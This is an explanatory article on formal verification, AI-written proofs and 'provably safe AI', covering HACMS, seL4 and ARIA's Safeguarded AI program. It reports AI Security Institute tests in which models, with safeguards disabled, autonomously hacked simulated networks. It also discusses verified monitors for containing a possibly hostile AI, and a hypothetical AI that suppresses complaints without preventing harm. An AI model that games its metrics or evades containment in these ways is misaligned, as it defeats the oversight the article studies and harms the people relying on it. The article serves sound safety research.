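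Two proofs about zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer, show how much a proof's guarantee depends on its specification. Ammann describes how a team at the Lean FRO, which develops the Lean proof language, used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib in Lean. The team proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original. Users want that guarantee, but a program that left every file unchanged would also meet it. The Anthropic project proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for the format, so its specification also describes what the compressed data must look like.

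AI is less help with choosing the specification, which Cook called by far the hardest part. His example was the rule that "all data at rest is encrypted". An engineer has to decide which methods count as encryption, and whether data is at rest if it circulates around a network without reaching a disk. Proofs also have to be maintained as the code changes. Renaming one variable can increase an automatic prover's running time from three seconds to 400, or prevent it from ever finishing. Fisher pointed to work that updates proofs automatically when a change does not affect the main argument.

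Success also varies with the proof language. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, on which ordinary models produced verified code for 82% of the tasks in one language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. These figures are already old for this field, and the Anthropic result suggests they understate what models can now do.

### What AI attackers can do

Attackers have also gained a lot. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks for models to attack. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one, which represented a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder networks with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency. By December, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero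 Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest one in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had never beaten it.

This network, which the institute calls Zero Energy, has stronger security controls. Its designers planted no way in, so the models had to find their own. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The median cost was $168.

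The conditions favored the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models extra access at the start. A real company might have noticed an intruder within five hours. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol had not succeeded under the same conditions, so the improvement between models is real.

Tests on real products point the same way but show more of a limit. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on finding and exploiting unknown flaws in real software and hardware:

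| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but used no new methods, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

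### Rewrite the software, or just lock the door?

The NCSC's finding complicates Fisher's argument. If good practice stops nearly every attack, an organization with limited money should probably begin by installing updates, requiring a second login step and removing old accounts, none of which needs a proof. Better code also wouldn't stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password, one of the problems Fisher and her co-authors set aside in their work on HACMS.

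However, the two kinds of advice are mostly for different people. A hospital can install updates, but rewriting the operating system is up to the company that sells it. Fisher's image of unlocked doors fits this quite well, because the locks she usually mentions, memory safety and generated parsers, are for software makers to add.

The institute's test is a reason to do both. The models got into Zero Energy even though it already had strong controls. The attackers the NCSC described often used cheap models, but cheap models will probably gain the abilities of today's strongest ones, and good practice may then stop fewer attacks than it does now. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that, after the institute published its results, the NCSC told organizations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack.

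Anthropic's security researchers expect defenders to have the advantage eventually, though they accept that attackers may have it at first. They compare language models to fuzzers, which people once feared would mainly help attackers and which are now a standard tool for defense. The comparison is reasonable for maintained software, where each repair is permanent and a proof can rule out further flaws of the same kind, but it is much weaker for software that nobody updates.

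### Systems that are hard to patch

Power and water companies often run software that is difficult to patch or that its maker no longer supports. Ammann therefore objects to relying on patches. Better tools for finding flaws could make these systems less safe, she argues, because attackers can use the tools immediately and the operators cannot act on what they find. In her view, bug-finding models help both sides about equally, but defenders must also wait for scheduled maintenance, work around old equipment and keep the service running, which gives attackers more time.

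Fisher comes closest to answering these complaints in her interview with Darktrace, where she says these industries are short of money and need tools that fix flaws as well as find them. She adds that the cost of leaving the flaws in place is very high and still rising. This answers the complaint about cost better than the complaint about time, because an operator with a free, correct patch may still have to wait months for a chance to shut down a turbine and install it.

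Operators also have good reason to be careful about installing patches. In 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software disabled millions of Windows computers. Fisher cites the failure as an example of what an attacker could do on purpose, but it also shows the damage a hurried patch can cause. Automatic repair would need strong evidence that each patch is safe, which is an argument for proof over testing.

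HACMS suggests that leaving most of the old software alone and putting a small verified component around it or in front of it is better than patching faster. The red team could take over the helicopter's camera partition and still not reach the flight controls. Ammann likewise proposes verified components at the edges of networks, which engineers could add to existing systems. Someone would still have to install these components, but only once, rather than installing a patch each time a new vulnerability is discovered.

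Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research center, would go further and redesign critical infrastructure so that attackers can reach less of it. If a pump takes no commands from the network, for example, nobody has to prove that it handles them correctly. But operators connected much of this equipment so they could run it remotely, and they would have to give up some of that remote control.

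Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting verification with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, and only where there is a definite plan to get the verified version into use. For larger programs and shorter deadlines, it recommends considering other defenses as well.

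## Can the same methods make AI systems safe?

When people talk about "provably safe AI", they may be making any of three claims:

- AI can help write ordinary software that comes with a proof.
- Verified software can contain an AI whose own behavior nobody has proved safe.
- People can prove that an AI itself will behave safely.

HACMS is mainly evidence that unverified code can be contained. Its researchers proved properties of conventional code that had exact specifications, and kept the unverified code in a separate partition. The best evidence that AI can write proofs came later, from Claude's 2026 work on open-source libraries. HACMS didn't attempt the much harder problem of proving that an AI will behave safely.

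### Containing an AI

On the helicopter, the red team had full control of Linux and still couldn't disrupt the flight. seL4's isolation proof assumes nothing about what a program inside a partition will try to do, so it would also apply to an AI model, however clever or hostile. The hardware would still have to match the proof's assumptions, which is harder for a large model spread over many graphics processors than for a helicopter's mission computer.

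An AI also has to produce output that people or machines act on. The helicopter's crypto component could reject any command without a valid key, but no such test separates good medical advice from harmful. Containment therefore works best where a simple program can check every output.

Suppose an AI drives a cart toward a wall. A small verified monitor checks each action before the cart carries it out:

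```
repeat:
    a = the AI's proposed action
    if the cart could still stop in time after a:
        do a
    else:
        brake
```

A cart moving at speed v, with brakes that slow it at rate b, needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. At 10 meters per second, with brakes that take off 5 meters per second every second, it needs 10 meters. The monitor allows an action only if the cart will still have enough distance to stop afterwards. Under full braking, the stopping distance shrinks exactly as fast as the distance to the wall, so the cart can provably always stop in time, whatever the AI proposes.

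It does depend on the brakes. If a wet floor cuts b from 5 to 4, the cart needs 12.5 meters to stop, and with only 10 meters available it hits the wall at about 4.5 meters per second. The HACMS red team similarly made a ground vehicle crash because its designers had modeled the braking badly.

Fisher has said that formal methods would help to sandbox an aggressive AI, and also that some assumptions always remain.

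### The argument for proof

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, of the research group Beneficial AI Research, made the boldest case for using these methods on AI in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They want AI systems to be proven safe, not just tested, because even a very intelligent AI cannot prove a false statement or do something provably impossible.

Because checking a proof is much simpler than finding one, people could let an AI they don't trust write both a program and its proof. They would need to understand only the specification and the checker. The checker for Metamath, a large collection of formal mathematics, is only 300 lines of Python.

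Tegmark and Omohundro would build the same check into hardware, so that chips could run only programs with the required proof. They imagine terrorists who use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make it, and spread it with drones. The design software, the processors, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the plot could fail at any stage.

They also argue that this is the only path to AI that people can reliably control. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every situation fitting a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it.

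That holds for a computer that the axioms describe completely, but for a machine in the physical world, a missing proof shows only that the axioms do not rule out a failure. The failure may still be impossible because of a fact that nobody wrote down. A proof may also exist but be too long for anyone to find.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a more flexible version. Tegmark, Omohundro and Ammann are among its 17 authors, so the two papers are not independent. The 2024 paper uses bridges as an example of what theory can add to trial and error. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better understanding of engineering later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

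Their approach has three components, and each can be weak or strong:

| Component | What it does | Weakest version | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes how the AI's outputs affect the world | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | None needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | None | Covers everything people might want in every context |
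| Verifier | Shows how far the AI meets the specification in the world model | No measurable guarantee | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

For the cart, the world model describes the brakes and the distance to the wall, the specification is that the cart must not hit the wall, and the verifier checks the proof about stopping distance.

The guarantee can be a probability instead of a certainty. Suppose the world model has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong at each step. A proof that the AI is safe for 100 steps then gives at least a 99% chance of safety in the real world. Over 10,000 steps, the guaranteed chance of safety falls to about 37%, even though the proof is correct.

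The verifier can check the AI's outputs, as the cart's monitor does, so nobody has to understand how the AI works. Much of what Dalrymple and colleagues call guaranteed safe AI is therefore a demanding form of containment.

### HACMS as a precedent

Neither paper builds its main argument on HACMS. Tegmark and Omohundro do not mention it, though they cite seL4 as an operating system that people proved correct with "gargantuan effort". Dalrymple and colleagues define their three components without referring to HACMS.

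Dalrymple and Ammann later cited HACMS while running ARIA's Safeguarded AI program. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said HACMS had proved that formally verified software could be "meaningfully secure". Ammann likewise writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the program's May 2026 thesis, that HACMS showed this was possible in principle. Dalrymple wanted to use AI to produce such software faster and more cheaply, perhaps starting with a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

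Both use HACMS as a precedent for verified software, which is fair. Neither claims that it showed how to prove an AI's behavior safe.

### Nobody has an exact definition of harm

The rule that a cart must not hit a wall is easy to state. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a harder case, a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. The rule could instead forbid only advice the chatbot believes to be harmful, but then someone would need a reliable way to find out what it believes.

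A measurable substitute may fail too. If a company used the number of complaints to measure harm, a capable AI might find ways to discourage complaints without preventing harm. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

The main reply is that many useful specifications are much simpler. For example, engineers could prove that a DNA synthesizer will not make certain pathogens. Engineers can also specify a whole system when they cannot specify its parts. Nobody can define exactly which images show a pedestrian, but engineers can state how much distance a car must keep from people.

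Dalrymple and colleagues add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of the goal. This is less true of testing, because a tester can recognize a harmful answer without first defining harm.

Even the simple cases need care. Tegmark and Omohundro call it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but a specification that required only valid credentials would still allow a replay attack like the one in HACMS, or an intruder with a stolen identity.

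### Models of the world are incomplete

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that provably safe general AI was feasible. He argued that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revised their theories. He also suspected that any design simple enough to prove safe would need an impossible amount of computing power.

Gaps in physics are a less serious problem than gaps in knowledge of more ordinary facts. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that current theories are extremely accurate under the conditions in which AI operates, and that unsolved problems such as quantum gravity make no difference there. But they concede that even perfect physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to people, because that also depends on the details of human cells.

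People's behavior is harder still to model. One proposal is to list the things a person might do, without giving each a probability, and have the verifier check them all. This could work for a pedestrian, whose speed is limited. But someone who reads a chatbot's advice might do almost anything, and if the list has to cover all of that, the verifier will be able to prove hardly any advice safe.

They also argue that an AI could threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably. If an AI can predict the world that well, they reason, people should be able to build an accurate enough world model. But a hostile AI needs only one plan that works, while a safety guarantee has to cover every plan. The AI can also learn by trial and error, and it does not need a model that people can inspect.

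Their more persuasive reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. Engineers can test and correct a braking model, for example, once they have written it down.

### Neural networks are not written like seL4

The developers of seL4 wrote its code so that they could prove it correct. Nobody writes a neural network that way. Its behavior comes from numbers set during training, often billions of them, which are not divided into parts with their own specifications.

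Tegmark and Omohundro accept this objection. They describe the inner workings of language models as "far too messy" for easy verification, and they expect that powerful AI software with proofs will generally not consist of neural networks. A neural network would learn first, and an AI would then extract what the network had learned, write it as ordinary code and prove the code correct.

They argue that this need not make the software slower. Neural networks learn well because small changes in their numbers cause small changes in the result, which makes it possible to work out how to improve the numbers during training. After training, ordinary code might do the same job just as efficiently.

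The difficult step is extracting the knowledge. Tegmark and Omohundro rely partly on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks carry out their computations. They also consider having an AI explain its own knowledge, but acknowledge that this might first require human-level general intelligence. In that case, the method could come too late to make the first such AI safe.

They were right to expect AI to become much better at writing proofs. But in late 2026, the leading AI models were still neural networks.

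Proofs about networks with narrower tasks are more realistic. Suppose a network controls a power grid. Ammann writes that proving directly that the network keeps the grid stable may be infeasible, but researchers can look for a Lyapunov function. This function gives every state of the grid a number, which is zero at the stable state and positive everywhere else. If the number always falls by at least, say, 1% at each step, it must approach zero, and the grid settles into its stable state. An AI can search for a suitable function, and a much simpler program can check it.

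This would be a proof about an AI's behavior as part of a larger system. But the grid has quantities that engineers can measure and an exact definition of "stable," and a general-purpose assistant has no equivalent of either.

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit, still hopes to find guarantees for far more capable systems. Its researchers want to define safety properties precisely before anyone builds the systems, much as cryptographers do. They also plan to look for proofs that some guarantees are impossible.

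### Fisher's view and AI Forward

Fisher's public statements are more cautious than the two papers. In May 2026, she told ARIA that AI is very flexible but can also do "something very stupid or untrustworthy". She called formal methods close to "the epitome of trust" but very difficult to use. She described Safeguarded AI as an attempt to get the best of both to gain "more confidence in AI-based systems", which is a much weaker goal than a guarantee.

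In 2023, while Fisher directed I2O, DARPA also started AI Forward, an initiative to find new directions for research on AI that the military could trust. It held two workshops that summer, one online and one in Boston. The themes were the theory of what AI systems can and cannot do, engineering methods that make them work predictably outside the laboratory, and teamwork between people and AI. Proof could contribute to the theory and the engineering, but the agenda was much wider than formal methods.

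### How Safeguarded AI changed

ARIA's program began with a more ambitious goal than verifying software. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) proposed combining scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs so that powerful AI could be useful without causing harm. ARIA turned the idea into its Safeguarded AI program, which has £59 million in backing (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*).

The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped that success would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", systems that would verify its work before anyone used it.

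The program had three parts. One group of researchers would build tools for writing models and specifications and for checking proofs. ARIA (2024) opened the first funding call for this work with £3.5 million. A nonprofit would receive £18 million to develop specialized AI systems that used the tools. Other teams would apply the results to problems such as running energy networks and designing clinical trials.

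ARIA dropped the specialized AI systems in late 2025. Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so general models would probably soon have many of the skills he had planned to pay for. He told colleagues that he would more likely than not reject every applicant. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Ilan Gur, Fisher's predecessor as chief executive, agreed, and ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools.

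ARIA then moved the applications to cybersecurity and canceled a planned second round of projects on physical systems. Projects already under way could finish, including one by the start-up HASH, which had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains.

ARIA said that reliable tools were needed most urgently in cybersecurity. It also said the original plan had relied on high-risk AI not becoming openly available, an assumption that had turned out to be wrong. A gatekeeper does little good if people can get the same abilities without going through it. Ammann added that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the program now focuses on making society more resilient.

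By May 2026, Ammann, who had helped to run the program since before it began, had replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple had become a technical adviser. Fisher, by then chief executive, discussed the transition with both of them, but ARIA does not credit her with the change of director or the move to cybersecurity. She does take credit for a new requirement that every ARIA program director write an "impact maximisation plan" for getting research out of the laboratory and into use.

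Ammann's thesis describes tools for large numbers of AI agents working in parallel. One is a database that accepts a theorem only after checking its proof, so agents can safely build on each other's work. As AI writes more of the proofs, more depends on the specifications and assumptions. Other researchers are developing ways to help people inspect these, for example by showing unexpected cases.

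The tools are meant to let people use AI agents without trusting them blindly. But one of Ammann's open questions is how much the program depends on the agents being reliable and aligned with what people want. A proof checker would reject a false proof from an untrustworthy agent, but it would accept a correct proof of a subtly wrong specification.

The program now puts most emphasis on verified software, where HACMS is a strong precedent, but it still includes some work on proofs about AI. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed an active project at Oxford on the formal certification of AI agents.

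The first call for the new cybersecurity work closed on 1 July 2026. Some teams applied to build and verify critical software, and others to attack it. In early December, ARIA was still promising in *Safeguarded AI* to announce the successful applicants "in the coming months". By then it had also opened a rolling call for more teams to build software, with AI central to the proofs. These teams will work in eight-week cycles and must state their threat models and assumptions. A separate red team will attack each system they produce, as in HACMS.
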